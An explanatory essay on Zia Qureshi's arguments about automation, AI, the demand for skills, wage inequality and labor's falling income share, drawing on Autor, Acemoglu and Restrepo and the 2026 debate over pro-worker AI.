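# Zia Qureshi on automation, AI and the future of work and wages

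## Qureshi's argument and the changing demand for skills

Zia Qureshi is an economist at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, who writes about how digital technology changes growth, jobs and the distribution of income. After a doctorate at Oxford, he worked at the International Monetary Fund from 1981 to 1986 and at the World Bank from 1987 to 2015. According to Brookings, he led the Bank's work on Korea during the Asian financial crisis and finished his time there as a director in the chief economist's office.

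Qureshi's main writings on work begin with a short op-ed, *The not-so-dire future of work*, published in 2017, two years after he joined Brookings. He then wrote an essay for BBVA OpenMind, a Spanish bank's publishing project, in 2019 and a working paper, *Technology, growth, and inequality*, in 2021. He edited the report *An Inclusive Future?* (2022), which has chapters by David Autor, Kaushik Basu and Dani Rodrik, and wrote its overview. With his Brookings colleague Brahima Coulibaly, he also edited a book, *Harnessing Technology for Inclusive Prosperity* (2024). Little of the underlying research is his own. Nearly every number in these texts comes from other economists or from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so his argument depends on their work.

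Qureshi's argument has hardly changed over the years. New technology alters which firms prosper and which skills employers want, while competition law, schools, training and social insurance adapt slowly. Qureshi holds that because of this lag, firms that cannot find people able to use a new tool do without it, and productivity growth stays with a few leading firms. The lag also keeps people with those skills scarce, so their pay rises faster than everyone else's. He relies on work by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal for the OECD, which found that over fifteen years from 2000, labor productivity rose about 45 percent in the top 5 percent of firms in each industry and well under 10 percent in the rest. In the United States, the richest tenth's share of income has risen from 34 to 46 percent since the early 1980s, while productivity growth has dropped to less than half its rate in the decade before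 the slowdown.

Qureshi relies on OECD studies to argue that the two trends share a cause and don't merely coincide. In those studies, technology spread more slowly in industries with weaker competition, and the gaps between firms were wider. In *Rising inequality*, written for Brookings in 2023, he points out that much the same technology reached all the rich countries, but inequality rose far more in some than in others. He attributes the difference largely to their institutions and policies.

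In the 2022 overview, Qureshi names three channels through which technology has raised inequality within countries. Pay has become more unequal among workers. Income has moved from workers to the owners of capital, which increases overall inequality because relatively few people own most of the capital. Capital income has also become more unequal, because dominant firms earn rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. Qureshi cites an estimate by Eggertsson, Robbins and Wold that US rents grew from a negligible share of national income in 1985 to about a fifth in 2015.

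The demand for skills belongs to the channel of unequal pay, and here Qureshi draws on Autor, a labor economist at MIT. Autor's chapter in the 2022 report divides four decades of economists' thinking into four successive models: a race between education and technology, the polarization of jobs, a race between automation and the creation of new tasks, and an "era" of uncertainty about AI that is hardly a model yet. Economists moved on each time because the current model could not explain something in the data. Autor also remarks that they became less optimistic about technology as they understood it better.

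### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tried to explain why pay had risen for people educated beyond secondary school in the Netherlands. Their numbers had grown greatly over several decades, which should have lowered their pay. He concluded that technology kept raising the demand for educated workers while schools tried to keep up. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz applied the idea to a long period of American history in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), which Qureshi cites when he writes that education has been losing the race. Economists call the demand side of this race skill-biased technological change, meaning technical progress that raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones.

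The race has a formula. Let P be the pay of skilled workers divided by the pay of less skilled ones (the skill premium, written as a ratio). Let S and U be the hours that the two groups work, and D an index of the relative demand for skill. Then

ln P = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily employers swap skilled and less skilled workers for each other. At σ = 1.5, a 1 percent rise in the relative pay of skilled workers leads employers to cut their relative use of them by 1.5 percent. The growth rate of skilled workers' relative pay equals the growth of relative demand for them minus the growth of their relative supply, all divided by σ.

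*Illustration with invented figures, σ = 1.5*

| Growth of relative demand for skill | Growth of relative supply of skill | Skill premium (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.5% a year | falls about 1% a year |
| 3% a year | 3% a year | stays constant |
| 3% a year | 1.5% a year | rises about 1% a year |

Technology advances at the same pace in every row. Slowing the growth of skilled supply from 3 to 1.5 percent is enough on its own to raise the premium, and after twenty years a pay ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.83. This is why Autor stresses that no particular level of education holds inequality constant. If a country stops adding graduates, its inequality rises. The effect also depends on σ. If employers found it twice as easy to substitute (σ = 3), the same slowdown would raise P by only half a percent a year.

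American history has rough counterparts. In the 1970s, when men could defer the Vietnam draft by enrolling in college, the supply of graduates surged and the premium fell. In the 1980s, college attainment among young adults levelled off and the premium rose sharply. Autor shows that an equation of this kind, with a smooth time trend standing in for demand, tracks the premium well from 1963 to 2012. But the trend is whatever curve fits best, and the equation includes no direct measure of technology, so a good fit cannot by itself show that technology drives the demand.

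Qureshi's own evidence for the race is mostly about the most educated workers. In the 2019 essay he reports that Americans with a postgraduate degree could expect to earn about 155 percent of a high-school graduate's pay in 1980 and about 215 percent in 2016. The ratio therefore grew by an average of roughly 0.9 percent a year. He also cites a study by Adalet McGowan and Andrews in which about a quarter of workers in OECD countries reported a mismatch between their skills and those their job required.

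The pay figures fit the race well. The mismatch figure is weaker support than it seems, because it also includes overqualified workers, such as a graduate who serves coffee, whom more training would not help. In *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, a commentary on Autor's survey, the research group Equitable Growth disputes that the United States has had any lasting shortage of college-educated workers.

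Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), the economists who did most to build the model, raise a harder problem in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*. They found that widening pay gaps between education groups explain 75 percent of the rise in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. They also infer that the relative demand for college workers has been growing more slowly. Qureshi cites the same paper on the "convexification" of returns to education, which means that the rewards have risen most steeply for graduate and professional degrees. Both findings matter for policy, because if most of the recent gain goes to people with a second degree, a clerk who completes a training course, or even a first degree, can expect much less than the 215 percent suggests.

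Some workers' real pay also fell, which led economists to look beyond the simple race model. By Autor's figures, the real weekly earnings of American men in full-time work fell between 1979 and 2017 by 21 percent among those with only a high-school diploma and by 25 percent among those without one. Men with postgraduate degrees gained 43 percent. Women gained at every level of education, though the least educated gained only slightly. In the usual version of the model, technology makes people better at their work, some more than others, and under standard assumptions everyone gains at least a little. A glut of less educated workers does not explain the losses either, because such workers became scarcer. In 1963 people who had not gone beyond high school supplied over three-quarters of all working hours, but by 2017 they supplied under two-fifths. Weaker unions, lower real minimum wages and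 foreign competition may account for part of the fall in pay. Autor argues that technology also accounts for part of it, but that its effect becomes visible only when one looks at the tasks workers do as well as their education.

### Why the middle shrank

Computers and programmed machines can do the parts of a job that a programmer can write rules for. Adding up figures, filing records, checking an invoice against an order and repeating the same weld all follow explicit steps. The cost of computing fell by double-digit percentages every year for decades, and employers no longer pay people to add columns of numbers by hand.

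Routine work, in this sense, can still require skill. Bookkeeping and machine work took training and earned a middling wage, which is why computers hurt the middle of the pay scale most. Jobs at either end were harder to automate because people can do them without being able to state the rules. A hotel cleaner knows to throw away a soda can left on the floor but not a perfume bottle, and conventional software has no good general way to make that distinction. Doctors and managers also rely on judgment they cannot fully spell out, but easier access to information and fast calculation make them more productive. Computers barely change the work of cleaning a room. Since most adults can learn that work fairly quickly, the pay stays low even when hotels want more cleaners.

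The result is job polarization, a falling share of middle-skill jobs while the shares of high-skill and low-skill jobs rise. Qureshi gives the averages for OECD countries from the organization's employment data:

| Type of job | Change in share of employment, 1995–2015 |
|---|---|
| High-skill (managers, technical professionals) | up about 7.5 percentage points |
| Middle-skill (clerical work, repetitive production) | down about 9.5 points |
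| Low-skill (mainly services such as personal care) | up about 2 points |

Simple skill bias cannot produce this pattern, because the least skilled jobs would then have shrunk fastest, and instead their share grew. Polarization also gives a reason why some people's pay fell in absolute terms. Computers can do clerical work, so skills that once earned clerks a living lose their market value. Both Autor and Qureshi note that polarization is much weaker in developing countries, because computers are rarer there and labor is relatively cheap.

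Under this theory, low-skill jobs can multiply while their wages stagnate. Most clerks who lose their jobs lack the credentials required for law, medicine or engineering, so many end up in food service, cleaning or care. Their arrival holds down pay for the people already working there.

Qureshi calls this downward movement an "inverse Lewis economy", citing Lance Taylor and Özlem Ömer, and also Peter Temin. In 1954 the development economist W. Arthur Lewis described growth in poor countries as a movement of surplus workers out of low-productivity farming into more productive industry, which raises average output per worker simply because people change sectors. In the inverse case, workers leave middle-skill jobs for less productive, worse-paid ones, which lowers the average. If a tenth of a workforce moves from jobs that produce $50 an hour to jobs that produce $30, average output falls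 by $2 an hour, even if productivity within each job stays the same. On a large enough scale, this movement contributes to both of the problems Qureshi describes, slow productivity growth and rising inequality.

The scale seems modest in the OECD averages, since high-skill jobs gained nearly four-fifths of the share that middle-skill jobs lost. But these shares do not track individual workers, and the new managers may well be young graduates who were never clerks. Autor's work on American data supports this. Polarization there consisted mainly of workers without degrees moving from middle-skill jobs into low-paid services, while graduates stayed concentrated in professional, technical and managerial work. The label therefore fits Americans without a degree. For rich countries as a group, Qureshi's figures are compatible with a good deal of upgrading, and he does not say how much of the workforce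 moved down.

### Training, and whether it can come in time

Qureshi thinks education is falling behind, and he has recommended since the 2017 op-ed that it adapt faster. He argues that a career of "learn, work, retire" should give way to learning throughout working life. He emphasizes adults partly because new entrants replace the workforce slowly. If a career lasts forty years, they replace about 2.5 percent of the workforce each year, so even flawless schools would need twenty years to equip half of it with new skills.

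Qureshi favors portable training accounts, which let workers build up rights to training over time and carry them from one job to the next. Rights tied to a particular employer tend to end with the job, just when the worker most needs them. France introduced such an account in 2017 as part of a broader "personal activity account", and Qureshi also points to Singapore. He would supplement the accounts with more apprenticeships, partnerships with employers, online courses, and student aid that older adults returning to college can use as easily as first-time students.

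Robert Skidelsky, the economic historian and biographer of Keynes, doubts that any of this can work quickly enough. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* (2019), he quotes the hopeful last line of Qureshi's op-ed as typical of the optimists. He argues that upgrading the skills of a workforce will "inevitably" take longer than automating the economy, even if the forecasts of automation are greatly exaggerated. In the meantime, he expects unemployment and under-employment, with people working fewer hours than they want or below their ability. He thinks this period has already begun. Automation has pushed more workers into less skilled jobs, he writes, and the mere possibility of it may be holding wages down. He also complains that talk of upskilling ignores the option of using machines to let people work less.

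"Inevitably" is stronger than Skidelsky's evidence. He measures neither the speed of retraining nor the speed of automation, though he does quote the McKinsey Global Institute's judgment that economies have taken decades to adjust to new technology. Qureshi's material also contains an argument against Skidelsky. If most firms adopt new technology slowly, as the OECD productivity figures suggest, then most workers have more time than the pace at leading firms would imply. This argument is awkward for Qureshi to use, however, because he counts that slowness among the problems that training should cure. Skidelsky's picture of displaced workers sliding into worse jobs is very close to the inverse Lewis economy that Qureshi described three years later. The two agree about much of what has happened but disagree about how much of it training can undo.

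Qureshi does not mention Skidelsky in the 2022 overview, but his writing answers much of Skidelsky's criticism. He never proposed training alone. In the op-ed that Skidelsky quotes, he already called for "innovative insurance mechanisms" to support workers while they adjust. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, he specifies unemployment and wage insurance, job placement, and pensions and health coverage that workers keep when they change employers. Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs, so it suits the kind of loss that polarization causes, where people find work again but earn less.

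In the 2021 paper, Qureshi also concedes a large part of the objection, writing that the need for retraining has far exceeded the capacity of continuing education and that lower-skilled workers typically have more trouble getting access to it. A portable account alone does not solve either problem. It gives a worker a claim on training, but somebody still has to run the courses, and a warehouse worker on shifts still has to find the hours to attend them.

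His position on automation has also shifted. In 2017 he called taxes on robots counterproductive and said that governments should not seek to slow the evolution of work. By 2022 he wanted them to fund more "labor-friendly innovation" and to correct tax systems that favor capital over labor, which encourages automation that destroys jobs without raising productivity. These measures stop short of a robot tax, but they act on the technology as well as on the workers, which is the sensible response if one suspects that Skidelsky is right about the relative speeds.

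None of these texts estimates how many displaced clerks could move into the growing jobs at the top, how long it would take or what it would cost. Without such estimates, Skidelsky's objection remains a serious worry that nobody has confirmed or answered. The American record is not reassuring, because men without degrees earned less at the end of almost four decades than at the start, although the United States never tried anything like Qureshi's full program in that time.

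Later work at Brookings has given more attention to the transition. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers facing AI into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Qureshi's 2017 op-ed did not include brakes. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan (2026) estimates the cost of insuring workers against disruption during the transition.

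## Automation that displaces workers and technology that creates new tasks

In the older model of a race between education and technology, technology makes people more productive at work they already do. This model does not explain well why pay fell for American men without degrees. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, built a model that can. In their model, technology can also take work away from people and create work nobody did before. Qureshi has drawn on their work since 2021 in his writing about automation.

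### How the task model works

In the model, production is a set of tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which involves designing the phone, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking quality, tracking stock and marketing. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

Automation moves tasks from labor to capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, split its effect on labor demand into a negative displacement effect and a positive productivity effect. Displacement lowers demand because the same number of people are left with fewer tasks. The productivity effect raises demand when, for example, a robot welds more cheaply than a welder. Cars then cost less to make, the factory can sell more of them, and it needs more people for the work that robots can't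 do.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the robot is than the worker. A robot that welds at half the cost leaves firms a lot of room to expand, while one that is only 2 percent cheaper takes over just as many tasks but leaves almost none. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", are therefore a greater threat to workers than much cheaper ones.

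New tasks raise labor's share of income again when people have the advantage in them, an effect economists call reinstatement. In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) count design, most manufacturing engineering, most back-office work and all programming as new compared with the first half of the twentieth century.

The average wage equals output times labor's share, divided by the number of workers.

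*Illustration with invented figures, 60 workers throughout*

| Situation | Output | Labor's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | 120 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | 105 | 50% | 0.875 |
| Small gain, followed by new tasks | 105 | 55% | about 0.96 |

Output has to rise by a fifth to keep the average wage unchanged. If it rises by only 5 percent, the economy still grows, but the average wage falls by an eighth. New tasks then recover about 70 percent of that loss. The estimate in the last row is conservative because it leaves out the extra output that new tasks normally bring. At a labor share of 55 percent, an output of about 109 would restore the old wage.

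A gain as small as 5 percent is plausible. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that industrial robots cut the cost of a task by about 30 percent. In the illustration, the work that moves to machines is worth a tenth of output, so a 30 percent saving on it raises productivity by only about 3 percent.

The illustration leaves out investment. Capital's income rises from 40 to 52.5 in the third row, and this higher return should attract more capital, which raises output and wages further. In the online appendix to *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that if firms can buy as much capital as they want at an unchanged price, better technology raises wages on average. Automation can still lower the pay of the group whose tasks it takes over, while other workers gain. So automation can make workers as a whole poorer only if capital is scarce, at least for a time. Qureshi's argument about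 inequality requires only that automation can make some workers poorer, which can happen even when capital is not scarce.

In the skill-bias model, pay for less educated workers cannot fall unless technology gets worse, because more productive graduates raise the value of the less educated people who work alongside them. According to the appendix's calculations, published estimates of the model imply that pay for less skilled workers should have grown by roughly 1 to 2 percent a year, but pay for men without college fell.

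The skill-bias model also requires too much productivity growth. To fit the rise in the college premium from 1963 to 1987, the productivity of skilled workers would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. That alone would have raised total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 percent. In the task model, growth of 0.54 percent a year is enough, because a change in who does which task can move wages a lot while cutting costs only slightly.

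### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

In the MIT news article *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Dizikes (2020) reports average displacement and reinstatement in American industries as percentages "of jobs". The underlying paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Unpacking Skill Bias*, measures both from labor's share of value added (roughly, an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms) in 44 industries, not from job counts. It takes the changes in that share over five-year periods that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain, and treats falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. Displacement of 10 percent means that labor's share fell by a tenth, for example from 60 to 54 percent, which can happen without anyone being dismissed.

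| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Displacement per year | Reinstatement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 17% | 19% | about 0.43% | about 0.48% |
| 1987–2016 | 16% | 10% | about 0.55% | about 0.34% |

Displacement totaled 17 percent over forty years in the first period and 16 percent over twenty-nine years in the second, so its yearly pace rose by about 30 percent. The yearly pace of reinstatement fell by more than a quarter. After 1987 the gap between them was enough to reduce a labor share of 60 percent to a little over 56 percent.

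Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these estimates from income shares, so their measure of displacement also includes anything else that lowers labor's share within an industry. They respond that their measures correlate closely with separate indicators of automation and new tasks. This makes their interpretation credible, though the numbers are still inexact.

New tasks also began to favor college-educated workers. Before 1987, industries with more reinstatement tended to have weaker growth in demand for college-educated workers relative to other workers. After 1987, 10 percent more reinstatement was associated with 7 percent more relative demand for college-educated workers, close to the 8 percent associated with displacement. Someone without a degree who lost routine work in the 1960s could often hope for similar new work, such as running a numerically controlled machine tool. By the 1990s, much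 of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which displaced workers could not easily get.

### How much wage inequality automation explains

Qureshi most prominently cites a finding by Acemoglu and Restrepo in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race, and whether they were born in the US. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost to automation, based on how much routine work its members did in industries that automated quickly, and compared this with the change in the group's pay between 1980 and 2016. The relative wage declines of the most exposed groups account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure.

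In the 2022 overview, Qureshi writes that automation may be responsible for "as much as 50-70 percent of the increase in earnings inequality". His "may" is appropriate, but "earnings inequality" is broader than what Acemoglu and Restrepo measured. They explain differences in average wages between demographic groups. Two native-born white men of the same age with the same degree belong to one group even if one teaches history and the other runs a hedge fund, so the study does not explain the gap between their wages. It also does not explain the rise in the richest tenth's share of income, which Qureshi discusses in the same chapter. Acemoglu and Restrepo's exposure measure picks up some offshoring as well as automation.

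Robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery account for 45 percent of the changes in industries' labor shares from 1987 to 2016, so more than half of the changes must have other causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested market power and the decline of unions as other explanations of wage inequality and found that neither played a major role.

*Tasks At Work* updates the estimates and adds a measure of new tasks. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12 percent and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its wage rose by 8.5 percent and its hours by 26 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the two forces together account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in pay between groups, and that skill bias in the older sense accounts for no more than a few percentage points. These effects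 are relative, so they don't show whether automation lowered a group's pay in absolute terms. A simple comparison of groups leaves out any productivity gain that everyone shares. It also misses the drop in pay that occurs when displaced workers compete for other people's tasks.

### From new tasks to excessive automation

In the 2017 op-ed, Qureshi is optimistic mainly because of new tasks. He cites an unnamed analysis in which new tasks and job titles account for about half of recent US employment growth. That can be true even if automation was displacing labor faster than new tasks were reinstating it at the time. Employment grows with the population as long as people accept the wages on offer, so a count of new jobs is weak evidence of whether demand for labor is keeping up.

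By 2022 Qureshi was giving less weight to new tasks. He still expected them to prevent mass unemployment, but warned that inequality "could reach much higher levels" anyway. In his 2021 paper he had also taken up a new concern, Acemoglu and Restrepo's "excessive automation", meaning technologies that displace workers with little gain in productivity. Acemoglu's usual example is supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work unpaid and no faster, so the store saves a little money but the economy gains very little.

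Part of Qureshi's explanation is tax. He cites estimates by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo that in the 2010s the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent and capital at 5 to 10 percent. Suppose, with invented prices, that a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. Add 30 percent to the worker's cost and 8 percent to the machine's, and the firm compares $130 with about $119. It buys the machine, although the machine uses up more resources. At equal tax rates the worker would keep the job. (Real taxes fall on the income from capital and not on the whole cost of a machine, so the true distortion is smaller.)

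Qureshi can consistently oppose both this bias and robot taxes, which he called "counterproductive" in 2017. A robot tax penalizes one kind of machine, while equal tax treatment of labor and capital removes a subsidy that firms get for replacing people. But the effect depends largely on how a government evens out the rates, which Qureshi does not specify. Cutting taxes on labor would not make robots more expensive, but raising taxes on capital would increase a carmaker's bill for a welding robot, much as a robot tax would. It would also increase the bill for a builder buying better drills for the crew.

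The reasoning behind the policies did change. The op-ed's hands-off advice makes sense if markets usually choose useful technology, while a warning about excessive automation makes sense only if they sometimes don't. Qureshi never says that he changed his mind, but his later position is easier to defend because he considers a possibility he ignored in the op-ed, that automation can displace people without being worth its cost.

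### The 2026 dispute over pro-worker AI

Acemoglu has since taken the idea of steering technology much further with fellow MIT economists David Autor and Simon Johnson. In February 2026 the Hamilton Project, a policy program at Brookings, published their paper *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by extending what people can do.

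Only technologies that create new tasks pass this test without qualification. Ethernet and fiber optics did, because buildings needed people who could plan and maintain far more complicated wiring. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but the electrician earns no more if the price of the work falls far enough. A pulse oximeter helps a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood sample and a laboratory, but it may take work away from someone else. A robot that installs cable fails the test outright.

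The proposal rests on the claim that companies invest too little in such tools. Part of the explanation is that developers already know how to sell automation and often see machines that outdo people at everything as the field's highest goal. The firms that buy the technology also have a reason to automate well-paid jobs, even where doing so lowers total output. For example, a worker might earn $30 an hour but be able to produce only $22 worth of output elsewhere, while a machine could do the same work for $26. The firm would save $4 an hour by automating, but the economy would lose $4 because it would spend $26 to free a worker who produces $22 in the next job. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target such jobs, though they acknowledge that their view of AI investment as a whole is an informal assessment.

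They propose nine kinds of policy. Several would spend public money on research grants, competitive prizes, and government purchasing in health care and education. Others would change the rules, for instance with more equal taxation of labor and capital, stricter antitrust enforcement, payment for people whose expertise trains AI, and looser licensing so that a nurse with good software can do more of what doctors now do.

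The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favors rapid adoption of technology, replied in August with *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*. The paper argues that living standards rise largely because people do old tasks with less labor. Tractors, for example, freed farmhands to do something else rather than giving them interesting new tasks on the farm. ITIF adds that many of the jobs machines might take, such as packing by hand or driving a taxi all day, are hard or dull, and that a country that holds back automation will lose investment to countries that don't. It recommends training displaced workers rather than interfering with the technology, which is very close to what Qureshi recommended in 2017.

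ITIF is right about the mechanism, which is the productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model. Tractors illustrate it well because they saved so much labor, whereas self-checkout would have been a harder example for ITIF to use. ITIF also treats a rise in income per person as proof that workers benefit, but in the illustration above, income per person rises by 5 percent while wages fall by an eighth.

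ITIF's evidence on displaced workers is weaker than it sounds. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ITIF says that about 66 percent of people displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years were working again, and that most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. About a third were therefore without a job, and the pay comparison leaves out people who could find only part-time work. The figures also cover all displaced workers, not just those who lost their jobs to technology. They do show that displacement does not usually shut people out of work permanently, but Acemoglu and colleagues never claimed otherwise. They write that automation is not "intrinsically undesirable" and that societies need both automation and tools that assist people.

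### Whether governments can tell in advance

ITIF would have done better to object that steering technology requires somebody to recognize a good tool before its effects are known, which the proposal's own examples suggest is hard.

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for custodial workers in the Pacific Northwest. It explains which product removes a grease stain and checks finished work by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker. They do not say the same of Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, although they guess that the underlying technology is much the same. The two tools differ in what their designers intended, and the three economists concede that they cannot forecast which approach will prevail. An employer could also buy a tool designed to help workers and later use it for surveillance.

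Their other cases are uncertain too. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. The US patent office's AI search tool may let examiners make deeper comparisons than before, or may simply save labor.

Whether ride-hailing was good for workers depends on which workers are counted. Acemoglu and colleagues classify it as not pro-worker because it made drivers' knowledge of the streets worthless. Between 2000 and 2018, average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average, while their number grew from about 289,000 to 780,000. These counts, from the paper's notes, imply an increase of 170 percent, but its main text gives around 60 percent. An official deciding in 2009 whether such an app was good for workers would have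 had to weigh the existing drivers against several hundred thousand people who preferred this work to their alternatives.

Displacement is slow to measure, even with hindsight. Acemoglu and Restrepo detect it from changes in an industry's labor share over five-year periods, by which time the machines are in place. New tasks are even harder to predict, because nobody can list the jobs that a technology will create, and AI may do some of those jobs too.

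Several of the proposal's measures don't require such foresight, so this problem doesn't defeat all of it. Taxing labor and capital equally removes a reason to buy so-so technology, and officials don't have to identify that technology for the change to work. Antitrust enforcement and looser licensing don't depend on rating individual tools either.

With grants and purchasing, the government is best placed to act as a customer, since it pays for 43 percent of American health care and 92 percent of school spending. It could buy an AI teaching assistant for a few districts, see how it affects pupils and teachers' work, and stop if the results are poor. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that federal incentives raised the share of hospitals using electronic records from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology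 quickly, but it doesn't show that officials can pick the right one, and a quick rollout makes a bad choice more expensive.

Qureshi proposes correcting the tax bias and supporting public research into "labor-friendly innovation." The case for correcting the tax bias is strong if the estimated gap is even roughly right. The research proposal is harder to act on because he does not say how an agency would recognize such innovation when choosing what to fund.

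## Bargaining power, employers and the gap between pay and productivity

In the task model, pay depends on how much work firms still need people to do. Qureshi thinks it also depends on bargaining power, and that American workers have lost much of theirs. In the 2021 paper he argues that dominant firms have gained monopsony power, the ability to pay workers less than their output is worth because they have few alternatives. Unions have also shrunk, and minimum wage laws have eroded. In his BBVA OpenMind essay, Qureshi also points to online job platforms such as TaskRabbit and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a few employers do much of the hiring.

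### How an employer can pay too little

A monopsony is strictly a market with a single employer, like a remote town with one mine, but economists now use the word more loosely. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, follows the economist Alan Manning, who argued in 2003 that employers have monopsony power whenever workers can't easily change jobs. People have to find another job, rearrange child care, perhaps switch health insurance, and leave friends at work. Few will do all that for an extra 20 cents an hour, so a firm that pays 20 cents too little keeps most of its staff.

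The standard formula is

wage = value of the worker's marginal output × e/(1 + e)

Marginal output is what one more worker adds to production. The elasticity e is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. When e is 4, workers get 80 percent of their marginal output. When e is 1, they get half, and as e becomes very large they get nearly all of it, as in a textbook competitive market.

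Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $20 an hour and e is 4. To attract four more people, it has to raise pay by 1 percent, to $20.20. The four new workers cost $80.80 an hour, and the raise for the existing staff costs another $20, so each new worker costs the firm about $25 an hour. The firm stops hiring when another worker would add less than that, and keeps paying about $20.

Monopsony explains low pay better than it explains pay falling behind productivity. If e stays at 4, wages stay at 80 percent of marginal output and grow just as fast as it does. For monopsony alone to lower pay by a seventh relative to output, e would have to drop from 4 to about 2.2. Qureshi offers no estimate of such a drop, and commutes and child care already tied people to their jobs in 1975. His argument about unions and minimum wages is stronger, because both can hold pay above the level that the formula gives,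 and both have weakened.

### Two gaps between pay and productivity

Qureshi takes his main figures on pay from Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, US labor productivity rose by about 75 percent and average real compensation by about 50 percent. Compensation for the median worker rose by less than 15 percent.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio at the end, if 1 at the start |
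|---|---|---|
| Average pay to productivity | 1.50 ÷ 1.75 | about 0.86 |
| Median pay to average pay | 1.15 ÷ 1.50 | at most 0.77 |
| Median pay to productivity | 1.15 ÷ 1.75 | at most 0.66 |

The first ratio reflects how income is divided between workers and owners. The second ratio, which reflects inequality among workers, fell further and accounts, in proportional terms, for more than three-fifths of the gap between median pay and productivity. Even if workers as a group had kept their share of income, the median worker's pay would still have fallen far behind productivity.

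Qureshi calls this a "decoupling" of wages from productivity, a term that can mislead because it could mean two different things. In *Productivity and Pay in the US and Canada*, Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers distinguish "divergence", where the levels of pay and productivity move apart, from "delinkage", where faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth. The American figures clearly show divergence but not delinkage. In *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?* (2018), Stansbury and Summers found that when productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay typically grew 0.7 to 1 point faster, so productivity growth still raises pay while other factors hold it down.

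In a reply, EPI called their claims about productivity "oversized" and objected that a minor change in how they treat unemployment substantially weakens some of the results. The strength of the link is therefore open to argument, but if it is close to what they found, Qureshi is right that faster productivity growth is part of the remedy for stagnant pay, though faster growth would not close the existing gap.

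### The falling labor share

The labor share, the part of total income paid to workers, equals average hourly pay divided by output per hour when both are adjusted with the same price index. Qureshi reports that it fell from the mid-60s to the mid-50s as a percentage of US nonfarm business income between about 2000 and 2015, roughly the same proportional drop as in the first row of the table. Because this drop began only around 2000, it cannot explain why median pay lagged in the 1980s and 1990s.

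The labor share has since fallen to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The two labor measures cover different parts of the economy, so their levels can't be compared directly, but both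 show that the decline Qureshi described in 2021 has continued.

Part of Qureshi's explanation is "superstar firms", a term he takes from work by Autor, David Dorn and others. Digital markets tend to favor the firms that grow large first, because software costs little to copy, users want to be where other users are, and large firms collect more data. These firms pay a smaller share of their income in wages. Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay 70 percent of their income to workers and the superstar pays 50 percent. If the superstar grows from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labor share falls from 66 to 60 percent, even though no firm has reduced the share it pays to workers. Qureshi compares Apple, the largest US firm in 2017, with AT&T, the largest in 1962. Apple was worth forty times as much and employed a fifth as many people.

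The growth of dominant firms can contribute to a lower labor share and less equal pay among workers even without monopsony, and even if those firms don't pay their own employees below market rates. Qureshi reports that leading firms pay better than others because they share some of their exceptional profits with their staff, although wages there have risen more slowly than productivity. That sharing widens pay gaps between firms. Outsourcing widens them further, because a bank that hires a contractor to clean its offices no longer shares its profits with the cleaners.

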